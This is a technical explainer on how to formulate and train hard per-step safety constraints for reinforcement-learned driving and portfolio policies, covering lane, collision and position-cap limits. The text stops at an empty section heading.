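# Hard per-step safety limits for learned driving and trading policies

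## What a hard per-step limit asks of a learned policy

A hard per-step limit is a requirement that an automated system must meet at every decision, so good behaviour at other times does not make up for a breach. A self-driving car must not hit anything or leave its lane. A trading program must not hold more of an asset than its position cap allows. When people write the controlling program by hand, they can include the limit as a rule. Many newer controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The limit is harder to secure in these controllers because standard reinforcement learning maximises an average, which can be high even if some steps break the limit.

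### A driving policy and a trading policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to an action. Here the policy is usually a neural network. At each step, or decision, it receives a description of the current situation (the state) and outputs an action. The environment, which during training is nearly always a simulator, then moves to the next state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The training algorithm runs many episodes, each from a starting point to an end. It isn't given the correct actions, so it uses the rewards to repeatedly adjust the network, making actions that led to more total reward more likely.

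Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies this way on a simulated map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy one. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The state includes the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the road edges and lane centrelines, and the car's own speed and position in its lane. Each action combines one of 13 steering angles with one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 metres per second squared. The policy gains 0.25 points for each waypoint the car reaches on its route and loses points for a collision, with a larger penalty at higher speed. At the heaviest penalty setting, it loses 2 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. One of the two networks trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving.

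The same training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also works on portfolios. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) replayed historical prices of the sector indices of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Each step is one trading day. The state holds 60 days of past returns, the portfolio's current make-up and measures of market volatility. The action is a new set of weights, the share of the money to put into each index and into cash. The reward approximates each day's contribution to the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of risk.

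This reward discourages volatility but has no term for a position cap. The set-up allows a weight of 1, which puts the whole portfolio into one index. If the fund had a 40% cap, training would treat holdings of 39% and 41% the same, apart from any difference in their returns.

### Why a good average can include a disaster

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks the limit does not guarantee that the policy will obey it, because the policy can earn enough reward elsewhere to offset the penalty.

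*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simulated car 0.5 points for reaching its goal and −3.5 for a collision. If these were the only two reward terms, a cautious policy that never collides but gets stuck behind an obstacle in ten runs out of 100 would average 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points. A faster policy that reaches the goal in 99 runs and collides in one would average 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.46. Training that maximises the average would therefore move towards the faster policy, even though it sometimes collides.

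Raising the penalty above 4.5 points per collision makes the cautious policy score higher. But if the faster policy improves until it crashes only once in 1,000 runs, the penalty must exceed 49.5 points, and at one crash in 10,000 runs it must exceed about 500. For any finite penalty, the faster policy still scores higher if its crash rate is low enough, and very large penalties on rare events also make the training signal noisy. The algorithm is following the objective its designers specified, which lets it trade crashes against arrivals at a fixed rate, while a hard limit allows no such trade.

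Averages are also misleading when large gains are rare, which matters more in trading. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) compares a policy that pays 10,000 with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing, with one that pays 100 with probability 99/100. The expected payoffs are 100 and 99, so maximising the expectation selects the first policy, which pays nothing 99 times out of 100.

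A better-designed reward may not fix this. The usual kind of reward is a single number that depends only on the current step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that such rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks, where the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average. This is one reason to state the limit separately from the reward.

### Three strengths of requirement

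Stating the limit separately from the reward requires two more quantities, a constraint function and a cost. The constraint function h is computed from the state (and, where needed, the action). It is zero or negative when the system is within the limit and positive when the system violates it. For a lane, h could be how far, in metres, the car's outermost wheel is past the line, so h is −0.3 when the wheel is 30 centimetres inside the line and +0.1 when it is 10 centimetres over. The cost is a non-negative signal, separate from the reward, that the environment records at each step that violates the limit. In its simplest form, the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

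What a designer then demands of h or of the cost can vary a good deal in strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort the demands into levels:

- A soft limit only encourages compliance, through a penalty or through a budget for the average total cost per episode.
- A probabilistic limit requires that h stay at or below zero with at least some stated probability.
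- A hard limit requires h to be zero or less at every step, without exception.

A lane-keeping policy drives ten episodes of 30 seconds each, or 300 steps at the Tartu rate. The car never touches the line in nine of them, but in the tenth it drives in the oncoming lane for two seconds, which is 20 steps with a cost of 1 each. The average cost is 2 per episode, so the policy satisfies a soft limit with a budget of 3. One episode in ten contains a violation, which would meet a probability bound of 20% and exceed one of 5%, although ten episodes are far too few to establish either result. The policy broke the hard limit at the first of the 20 steps.

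The nine clean episodes offset the bad one in the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety condition, a cap on expected accumulated cost, does not guarantee that every run stays under the cap. More training does not fix this, because single runs can break the limit even under the best policy that the average budget allows, as Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching*. The average also does not distinguish rare severe failures from frequent mild ones. If the car had instead brushed the line for two steps in each of the ten episodes, the average would still be 2. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to this equal treatment in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*.

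Some requirements fall between a limit on the average and a hard per-step limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives every run a damage budget that it may never exceed. With a budget of 3 steps, the tenth episode fails even though the average passes. A budget of zero gives the hard limit.

A probability bound must specify the period it covers. If a policy keeps its lane with probability 99.99% at each step, the chance of at least one violation over a 300-step episode can still reach 3%. An hour of driving contains 36,000 steps, so the expected number of violating steps is 3.6. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) therefore distinguishes a bound on the whole episode from limits that apply at each step.

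The probability that an episode contains any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps in it. An average budget of 0.01 violating steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. A budget of zero allows none, because costs cannot be negative and cancel out. In theory, a strict enough limit on the average becomes a hard limit. But the algorithm can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and an estimate of zero is compatible with a small true value.

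Soft limits are sensible for some purposes. Roy and Romoff (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a video-game character to stop jumping needlessly and suggested a threshold of 10%. Jumping 11% of the time would do little harm. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as collisions in driving. Yet according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint. Soft methods are attractive because the policy learns the limit from experience, so they need no explicit model of the vehicle or its surroundings.

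Researchers use the word "hard" in two different ways. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the problem statement requires it at every step. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, looks at what the method can guarantee, so he classifies several algorithms with per-step constraints as soft. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work. Their constraint is hard in the formulation, but the method learns from data which actions are safe, so they measure the trained policy's safety by experiment. Bouvier's usage is more useful to anyone who has to deploy the policy, because requiring a limit in the problem statement does not ensure that the trained policy obeys it.

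### The cap, the lane and the collision

How much a hard limit demands depends on how much of the outcome the policy's own action settles.

The position cap is the easiest case. Before a trade, the program has its current holding, the order size and the cap, so simple arithmetic shows whether the order would break the limit. Sending no order is nearly always possible, and it keeps the holding within the cap unless the cap is stated as a share of the portfolio or in money, because prices move between decisions. For example, if a fund of 100 holds 40 in one stock under a 40% cap and only that stock's price changes, a 10% rise takes the holding to 44 out of 104, or 42.3%. This breach without a trade is called a passive breach. The trading policy in *When News Gets Old* (2026) can run into it, because one of its target portfolios puts 40% into a single stock and its option to hold keeps the existing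 shares while their weights drift. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) includes the same drift in its model of state transitions. A cap counted in units of the asset avoids the problem, since a price change doesn't affect the number of units held.

A lane boundary is harder because the policy outputs a steering angle, and the car's position also depends on its tyres, mass and speed. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and hid it from the policy. A car that enters a bend with a 30-metre radius at 17 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 9.6 metres per second squared to stay on the curve. The tyres can supply 12.8 with friction at 1.3 but only 6.9 at 0.7, so at the lower value the car runs wide whatever the steering angle. Delay adds to the difficulty, because if sensing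 and steering together take 0.2 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels four metres before a correction begins.

At the entrance to that bend, the car is still inside its lane and h is still negative, but a violation is already unavoidable. A policy under a hard limit therefore has to stay in recoverable states, those from which some sequence of available actions keeps the car within the limit from then on. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two policies that start close to the road edge. The one trained by reinforcement learning slows down and steers back early. The one trained to imitate recorded drivers steers too little and drifts off the road, plausibly because careful human drivers seldom get that close to the edge and the recordings contain few examples of recovery.

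Whether a policy can keep a no-collision limit depends partly on what other drivers do. Zhao and colleagues describe collision avoidance as a constraint that depends only on the current state, which is true of checking it, since the current scene shows whether two vehicles overlap, but not of keeping it. Sisask and colleagues examined the 15 collisions between their better-performing policy and other vehicles in a test simulator. In three, another car had hit theirs from behind, and in one, another car had caused the collision by driving into oncoming traffic. In a fifth, the test route began with the car already in collision. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar split on a larger scale. Its policies that trained on 50,000 maps without human examples collided in 7.6% of tests among rule-based traffic, and were at fault in 3.8%.

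The collision rate also depends on the traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested driving policies that had trained among copies of themselves. They seldom caused collisions among those copies, but their collision rates were not as low among cars that follow a simple rule-based model. No policy can meet a "never collide" requirement on its own, because other drivers may drive into it. A workable requirement has to include assumptions about how other drivers behave.

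### Where a limit can act

Designers can build the limit into training, so that the algorithm looks for a policy that earns reward while keeping violations low. They can use output construction, which shapes the last stage of the policy so that every action it can produce satisfies the limit. Or they can add an action filter outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action at run time and passes, changes or replaces it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* advises combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter at run time, because the penalties let the policy learn efficiently and the filter provides the safety needed in deployment.

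## Writing lane, collision and position limits as constraints

To turn "stay in your lane" into a constraint function, an engineer has to decide which part of the car to measure against which part of the line, when to measure, what value counts as a violation, and when the car may cross anyway. These decisions can change whether the same drive counts as safe. For example, a car with its tyre on the paint violates the limit if the engineer measures to the inner edge of the line, but not if they measure to the outer edge.

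The engineer also has to decide how strictly to apply the function. The formulas for this are the same for lane, collision and position limits.

### From an average to every step

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write sₜ for the state at step t, aₜ for the action, r for the reward and c for the cost. The policy should

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

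Here E is the average over runs, Σ sums over the steps of one run, and d is the budget. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Discounting can make a late crash count for very little. If a crash counts as 1 and ends the run, γ = 0.99, and there are ten steps a second, then a crash 50 seconds into a drive happens at step 500 and adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the discounted total. A policy that crashes at that point in every run therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01 on that total.

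The discount also changes the units of the budget. Roy and Romoff point out that if the cost is 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected discounted sum is the probability of the behaviour multiplied by a constant. Over a long run with γ = 0.99, that constant is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A designer who accepts the behaviour at 10% of steps should therefore set the budget to 10.

A probability constraint limits the chance that a run contains any violation:

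P(h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

T is the last step of the run and δ is the risk the designer will tolerate. To keep the risk over the whole run below δ, the limit on the risk at each step has to be far tighter. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million risk of a violation and there are ten steps a second, the chance of at least one violation in an hour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5%. An hourly risk of one in a million would require a per-step risk of about 2.8 in 100 billion.

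Treating violations as independent across steps is crude, because a car that is over the line at one step is usually still over it at the next. If violations come in stretches of 20 steps, the same per-step rate means that only about 0.18% of hours contain a violation. A per-step risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how violations cluster.

The state-wise constraint has no average and no tolerated risk:

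h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0

Zhao and colleagues treat problems with hard per-step limits as a special type of constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) that limits the cost of each transition, instead of the expected total cost as in an ordinary CMDP.

### What a zero budget means

An ordinary CMDP can express the state-wise limit if its budget is zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the cost at every step is zero with probability one. Discounting doesn't change this, because a cost discounted to 0.0066 is still more than zero.

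In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the cost to 1 whenever h is positive and 0 otherwise, then add up the discounted future cost from a given state. The sum is zero exactly when the policy never violates the limit from that state onwards.

A zero budget forbids every violation, so it also doesn't matter how the designer scales the cost. Zhang and colleagues count violating steps, while Li and colleagues use the size of the violation, max(h, 0). With a positive budget, these can give very different results. A car that is 0.1 metres over the line for 20 steps and a car that is two metres over it for one step both total 2 by size, but they total 20 and 1 by count.

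A limit that must hold with probability one is hard to meet for policies that choose actions at random. Many training algorithms have the network output a bell curve over steering angles and then draw an angle from it. The curve gives some probability to every range of angles, including those that take the car out of its lane, so the policy can't meet a zero budget, however well it is trained, unless something cuts off the dangerous part of the curve. Li and colleagues state that a random policy stays within the limit if it only draws actions that keep the limit achievable.

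The difficulty with hard limits is therefore in training the policy. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that a batch of 1,000 will contain no crash, so its measured crash rate will usually be exactly zero. Allowing no violations also causes trouble for the usual training method, because the multiplier on the violation penalty can rise but never fall.

Some formulations fall between an average budget and a state-wise limit. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected future cost separately at every state and action the policy can reach, so thousands of uneventful states cannot offset a rare dangerous one. The bound is a small number ε, usually above zero.

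Zhou and colleagues prefer this to a state-wise limit because of situations such as two cars meeting in a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than yielding, since the other driver's behaviour is uncertain. They argue that a constraint on the state alone would keep the policy out of the corridor, so it would never learn to negotiate its way through. Whether the constraint has this effect depends on the choice of h. If h is positive only when the cars touch, entering the corridor isn't itself a violation. The corridor becomes off limits only if the designer also assumes that the other driver might do anything, which would cause trouble on nearly every road.

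### The lane: which tyre and which edge

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a legally binding lane limit. It covers cars that keep their lane without driver input at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must ensure that the car "does not unintentionally cross any lane marking". The regulation measures this from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking.

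For one side of the lane, this gives

h = y(tyre) − y(line)

where both distances run outwards from the lane's centre. The constraint function for the whole lane is the larger of the values for the left and right sides. Suppose the line is 15 centimetres wide and the tyre covers the inner ten. Then h is −0.05 metres and the car is within the limit. Measured to the inner edge, h would be +0.10.

Measuring only the front tyre works on the roads that the regulation covers, but it can fail on tighter bends. When a car turns slowly, its rear wheels follow a tighter curve than its front wheels. With 2.8 metres between the axles, the difference is less than a centimetre on a motorway curve with a 500-metre radius, but about 13 centimetres on a bend with a 30-metre radius. On the tighter bend, the front tyre could be five centimetres inside the line while the rear tyre is eight centimetres over it.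 In a city, the same limit should therefore use the largest value over all four tyres.

The regulation gives other vehicles a more generous threshold. Another car counts as cutting in only when it crosses a line 0.3 metres beyond the outer edge of the lane marking. A car that drifts slightly over the marking therefore doesn't count as cutting in, although the automated car would break its own limit by drifting as far.

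The word "unintentionally" is harder to put into code. A car with sufficient sensors to the front, side and rear may cross a marking on purpose in four situations: to change lanes, to avoid an imminent collision, to clear a path for emergency vehicles, or to pass an obstacle partly blocking the lane. Further conditions apply. For example, the car may enter the next lane to pass an obstacle only if an ordinary lane change isn't possible. It should aim to add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and if it crosses by more than a metre, it must assess the traffic in that lane as it would for a lane change.

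A moving boundary can express these exceptions. Normally y(line) is the outer edge of the marking, but it becomes the far edge of the neighbouring lane when the conditions for crossing hold. These conditions have to come from measurements of the scene, such as the free space beside the car. If the policy could meet them by declaring an intention to cross, training would reinforce doing so whenever crossing increased the reward.

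The function also needs a memory. If a parked lorry drives away while a car is halfway around it, the reason for crossing is gone. Without a memory, the boundary would move back at once and h would jump to about one metre. The United Nations regulation avoids this by requiring the car to aim to return completely to its lane once the situation has passed. In code, the state needs a variable recording that the manoeuvre began lawfully, and the constraint must allow some time to finish it.

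The wording above comes from the version in force since January 2023, and later versions may differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises supplements up to 2025, which deal with other details, such as the roads on which lane changes are permitted. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those open to modification at a meeting in June 2026.

### The collision: any contact, or only preventable contact

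If d is the distance between the outline of the car and the nearest object, the simplest collision limit is

h = m − d

with a small margin m, such as 0.1 metres. The margin is necessary because otherwise h would be exactly zero when the two objects touched, and zero counts as within the limit.

The time between measurements matters more for collisions than for the lane limit. A car crossing a junction at 20 metres per second moves two metres in 0.1 seconds, so it could clip the corner of another car between two steps even if the cars are apart at both measurements. So h should use the smallest distance between the cars during the whole interval, which a simulator can find by running its physics in shorter time steps than the policy uses.

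This function counts every contact, including one in which another driver hits a car that is waiting at a red light. The United Nations regulation sets a narrower duty: the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For some situations, it turns this into numbers. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

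where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking. The formula corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the system must avoid hitting it. At ten metres, this duty doesn't apply. The rule also assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

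Whether a contact counts then depends on how large the gap was when one car cut in, which can't be determined from the cars' positions at impact. The simulator has to store that gap as part of the state and record a cost on impact only if the gap was large enough.

A narrow definition can also teach the policy to ignore collisions that it can't prevent. If a car cuts in nine metres ahead and the resulting collision isn't penalised, the policy has no incentive to brake and reduce the impact. The regulation addresses this by requiring the system to carry out manoeuvres that minimise risk whenever it detects a risk of collision, and by forbidding it to switch off when it may not succeed. A designer can do something similar by prohibiting preventable contact with a hard limit and adding a penalty for impact speed to the reward, whoever is at fault.

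For situations without a specific formula, the regulation requires the system to perform like a competent and careful human driver. The UN's wider rules for fully automated driving, adopted in June 2026, similarly require the system to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The draft text reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and has a six-month waiting period before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026). To turn the comparison with a human driver into a constraint function h, an engineer would need a model of what that driver would have done in the same situation.

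### The position: units, money or share of the fund

For a position cap, let q be the number of units the fund holds, a the number it is about to buy, p the price and V the fund's total value.

| Cap stated in | h after the order | What can break the cap without a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Units | q + a − maximum units | Almost nothing, apart from events such as a share split |
| Money | (q + a) × p − maximum value | A rise in the price |
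| Share of the fund | (q + a) × p / V − maximum share | A rise in the price, a fall in the other holdings, or withdrawals by investors |

Capping a position in units poses a different kind of problem for the policy than capping it as a share of the fund. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) distinguishes settings where only actions can be unsafe from those where states can be unsafe too. The algorithm can consider each step separately in the first setting, but in the second, an action that is harmless now may lead to a violation later. A cap in units falls in the first, simpler setting, and a cap on the share of the fund falls in the second.

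An engineer also has to decide how to treat orders that the fund has sent but the market hasn't yet filled. Suppose the cap is 1,000 shares and the fund holds 800, with an unfilled order to buy 150 more. A new order to buy 100 would take the holding to 1,050 if both orders fill. A strict h therefore adds all unfilled purchases to the holding. It shouldn't subtract unfilled sales, because those may never go through. If the fund can also hold a negative position to bet on falling prices, a second function should limit that position by subtracting all unfilled sales from the holding and ignoring unfilled purchases.

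The remaining decision is whether to measure the cap all the time or only when the fund trades, and fund law mostly measures it at the trade. The European Union's UCITS directive, which governs most funds sold to the European public, normally limits a fund to 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. Member states can raise this to 10% if the holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of the fund's assets. If a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, Article 57 sets no fixed deadline for correcting the excess but requires the fund to make this a priority in its sales, with due regard to its investors' interests.

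Under the US Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund may call itself diversified if, for at least 75% of its assets, it limits each company to 5% of the fund's total assets and 10% of that company's voting shares. A fund that has met these conditions keeps its diversified status even if later shifts in value put it outside the limits. It loses that status only if it is outside the limits right after a purchase and at least partly because of that purchase. US tax law has a separate diversification test at the end of each quarter, with a similar exemption.

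A rule of this kind has a convenient form. If w is the asset's share of the fund just before an order and w′ is its share just after, at the same prices, then

h = w′ − max(cap, w)

The order must not take the share above the cap or, if the share is already above the cap, raise it further. For a fund at 11.8% under a 10% cap, selling makes h negative, doing nothing makes it zero, and buying any more makes it positive. Sending no order always satisfies this limit, so the policy always has a permitted action.

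But the policy could then stay at 11.8% indefinitely, which Article 57 doesn't allow. To represent the duty to correct the excess, the state needs a clock that starts when the passive breach begins, and a limit on how long it may run. The firm has to choose that limit itself.

### Legal states that are already lost

A car is 0.30 metres inside the line and drifting towards it at 0.8 metres per second. Its steering takes 0.3 seconds to respond, after which it can reduce the sideways speed by 2 metres per second every second. During the delay, the car drifts 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 metres. Stopping the drift takes another 0.8²/(2 × 2) = 0.16 metres. The car therefore needs 0.40 metres but has only 0.30, so it will end up 0.10 metres over the line even with the best possible steering.

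The constraint function is still −0.30 at this point, and the car won't cross the line for nearly 0.4 seconds. But the crossing became unavoidable about an eighth of a second earlier, when the car was 0.40 metres from the line. At ten steps a second, the last decision that could have prevented it came two steps earlier, when the car was 0.46 metres inside the line. A training signal that appears only when the tyre crosses the line arrives about six steps after that decision.

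Li and colleagues define recoverable states with a function that looks ahead. For a given policy, take the largest value that h will reach from the current state onwards. Then take the smallest such value that any policy could achieve, and call it V. If V is zero or less, the state is recoverable. For the drifting car, h = −0.30 and V = +0.10. When the movement of the system is predictable, V for a state and an action has a simple form:

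V(s, a) = max(h(s), V(next state))

where V(next state) assumes the best possible actions from then on. The policy should choose only actions for which V(s, a) is zero or less. In a recoverable state there is always at least one.

Once V is positive, no action can prevent a violation, but some actions lead to a much smaller one than others. Slowing the drift at only 1 metre per second squared would take the car 26 centimetres over the line instead of 10. In such states, the method of Li and colleagues stops optimising for reward and favours actions that reduce the worst violation. A cost of 0 or 1 would be less useful because it doesn't measure how far over the line the car goes.

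Shi and colleagues find the safe states by working backwards from the end of an episode. At each step, they keep only actions that can't lead to a state they have already ruled out. Their algorithm requires advance knowledge of which states could follow each action, but not how likely they are. It also requires one plan known to be safe, since otherwise it could violate the limit in its first episode.

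For collisions, the list of possible next states has to account for what other drivers might do. On an ordinary two-way road, an oncoming car can always swerve across the centre line too late for anyone to react. If the designer includes this possibility, almost no state on the road is recoverable, and the limit rules out driving there. The United Nations regulation makes an exception for oncoming vehicles in the car's own lane, where the system must try to reduce the effects of a collision but doesn't have to avoid it.

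Passive breaches create the same difficulty for a cap on a single stock's share of a fund. If a fund of 100 has 10 in one stock, exactly at a 10% cap, a 20% rise in that stock alone takes the holding to 12 out of 102, or 11.8%. If investors instead withdraw 15 and the fund pays them from its cash, the holding is 10 out of 85, which is also 11.8%. Selling 1.8 of the stock after the price rise brings it back to the cap, so this breach is easier to correct than a collision, but it still violates a continuous hard limit.

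### Margins

To stay in recoverable states, the policy has to stop short of the legal limit. For the lane, the drift calculation gives a tighter constraint:

h + 0.3u + u²/4 ≤ 0

where u is the speed towards the line in metres per second, the 0.3 is the steering delay, and the 4 is twice the sideways braking. The margin grows quickly with speed. At 0.2 metres per second the car needs seven centimetres, and at 1.2 it needs 72. A fixed margin of 40 centimetres would be excessive in the first case and too small in the second. It would also take up half of the available space in a 3.5-metre lane, where a car 1.9 metres wide has only 80 centimetres on each side.

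For a cap on the share of the fund, the highest safe starting share is

cap / (1 + r × (1 − cap))

where r is the largest rise between two decisions that the fund wants to withstand, with everything else flat. Under a 10% cap, a fund that wants to survive a 20% rise has to start at or below 8.5%. For a 5% rise, 9.6% is enough. If a takeover bid could double the price overnight, the fund would have to stay below 5.3%. No positive holding is safe against a rise of unlimited size, so a cap that applies at every moment always rests on an assumption about how far prices can move. A cap that applies only to trades doesn't need this assumption, which is a good reason to check what the rule actually requires before building in a margin.

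The policy or action filter should use the tightened limit to make decisions, while tests should count violations of the original limit. Otherwise, a car that enters its safety margin without touching the line would appear in the results as a failure.

### When limits conflict

A policy may be able to satisfy either of two limits but not both at once. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't stop for a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, because it needs 25 metres. It could avoid the obstacle by moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared, which takes about 0.9 seconds and 18 metres of road, but it would leave its lane. Separate lane and collision checks would both pass, because braking in a straight line satisfies the first and swerving satisfies the second.

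The designer therefore has to check the limits together and decide which one to relax. Under the United Nations regulation, the car may cross the lane line to avoid a collision only if this is at least as safe as braking. It must not cause another collision or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. A car without adequate sensors to the side and rear must stay in its lane even in an emergency. This makes sense, because such a car can't reliably detect whether leaving the lane would cause another collision.

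Combining the limits into one weighted penalty is a poor way to set this order. Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to avoid both obstacles and falling, using a separate recovery policy for dangerous moments. The results were very sensitive to the weight on falling, and when that weight was high, the recovery policy ignored the obstacles. Separate constraint functions with an explicit order avoid this problem. In a state where the policy cannot meet every limit, it first minimises the collision violation and only then the lane violation.

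Conflicts between portfolio limits are often visible before training. If a fund must invest all its money in eight stocks but may hold at most 10% in each, it can invest at most 80%, so no portfolio meets all the rules. Other conflicts appear only in operation. If a price rise pushes a holding above its cap and the exchange then suspends trading in that stock, the fund can't sell, and a limit that applies at every moment stays violated whatever the policy does.

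## Training a policy under the constraint

The simplest way to train a policy to keep the limits is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Constrained training adjusts that penalty automatically, and some newer methods set it separately for each state or train a second network to predict violations. Several of these methods cut violations sharply, and a few of the resulting policies completed a test without any. But none of the methods ensures that a neural network will keep the limit at every step after the test.

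### How large a penalty has to be

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed why a fixed penalty works poorly when accidents are very rare. In its example, a policy learns to overtake. A run without an accident has a return (total reward) between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly it drives. A run with an accident returns −r. The aim is to keep the accident probability p to at most one in a billion runs.

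The penalty r has to outweigh anything the policy could gain by exceeding the risk limit. A reckless policy that always overtakes, and crashes with probability p, averages at most (1 − p) − pr. A timid policy that never crashes averages at least −1. The timid policy is certain to score higher only if r exceeds about 2/p, which is two billion when p is one in a billion, so a penalty of ten billion leaves some margin.

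Accidents then reduce the average return by pr = 10, which is a manageable number. The trouble is how much the return varies from run to run. The variance of the return R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to E[R²], and the other runs can't reduce it, because squares are never negative. The average E[R] can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

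Here pr² = 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, and the subtracted term is about 121. The variance is therefore about 100 billion, while returns that stay between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1.

The training algorithm has to estimate from a sample of runs which changes to the network raise the average return. The typical error of an average over N runs is √(variance/N), so with a variance of 10¹¹, reducing the error to 0.1 would take ten trillion runs. Estimating the direction in which to change the network is even harder.

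Accidents happen once per billion runs on average, so most of the time the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' demonstration, a merging task, a run lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion runs take about 790 years of driving. Even the Tartu network that trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving would have encountered fewer than one such accident on average.

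Training algorithms often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, from the return of each run. But if the average is about −10 and one run returns −10 billion, subtracting the average changes almost nothing, and estimating a better baseline is subject to the same noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the policy learn only driving goals and left the hard constraints to a planner that involves no learning.

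### Making rare accidents common in a simulator

Importance sampling makes accidents more frequent in a simulator than their natural rate of one in a billion runs. It starts many runs in dangerous scenes and gives each of them less weight in the average to compensate. If accidents happen with probability q in the simulator instead of p, each one counts with weight p/q, and the variance falls from about pr² to about (pr)²/q. For q = 1%, the variance is 10²/0.01 = 10,000, which is ten million times smaller. A million runs are then enough to estimate the average to within 0.1, and a fast simulator can run that many.

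Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the billion-run minimum as a bound for any algorithm that optimises the average return. The bound holds only if the runs come from the true distribution of traffic, so importance sampling gets around it. How much this helps depends on what the designer knows about accidents.

Suppose one accident in ten is of a kind nobody thought to include in the dangerous scenes. These accidents still happen in only one run in ten billion, and they alone add 10⁻¹⁰ × 10²⁰, or ten billion, to the variance. A million runs will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will look precise even though it leaves out a tenth of the risk.

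Computing the weights also requires knowing how often each dangerous scene really occurs. If pedestrians step out from behind parked vans ten times as often as the designer assumed, training applies only a tenth of the intended penalty to hitting them. If the simulator changes other drivers' behaviour at every step, the weights multiply. A factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 22 billion over 250 steps, which brings the noise back. Changing only a few events per run, such as making one car brake suddenly, works better.

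Once the policy learns to handle the scenes that used to cause accidents, its remaining accidents come from other scenes, which the designer then has to find and make frequent in training too.

A designer can avoid the weights by training on dangerous scenes more often than they occur, which acts like a larger penalty. If accidents happen in 1% of runs and the penalty is 1,000, the average loss is again 10 points per run. However, the policy may become too cautious for ordinary traffic.

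### A penalty that adjusts itself

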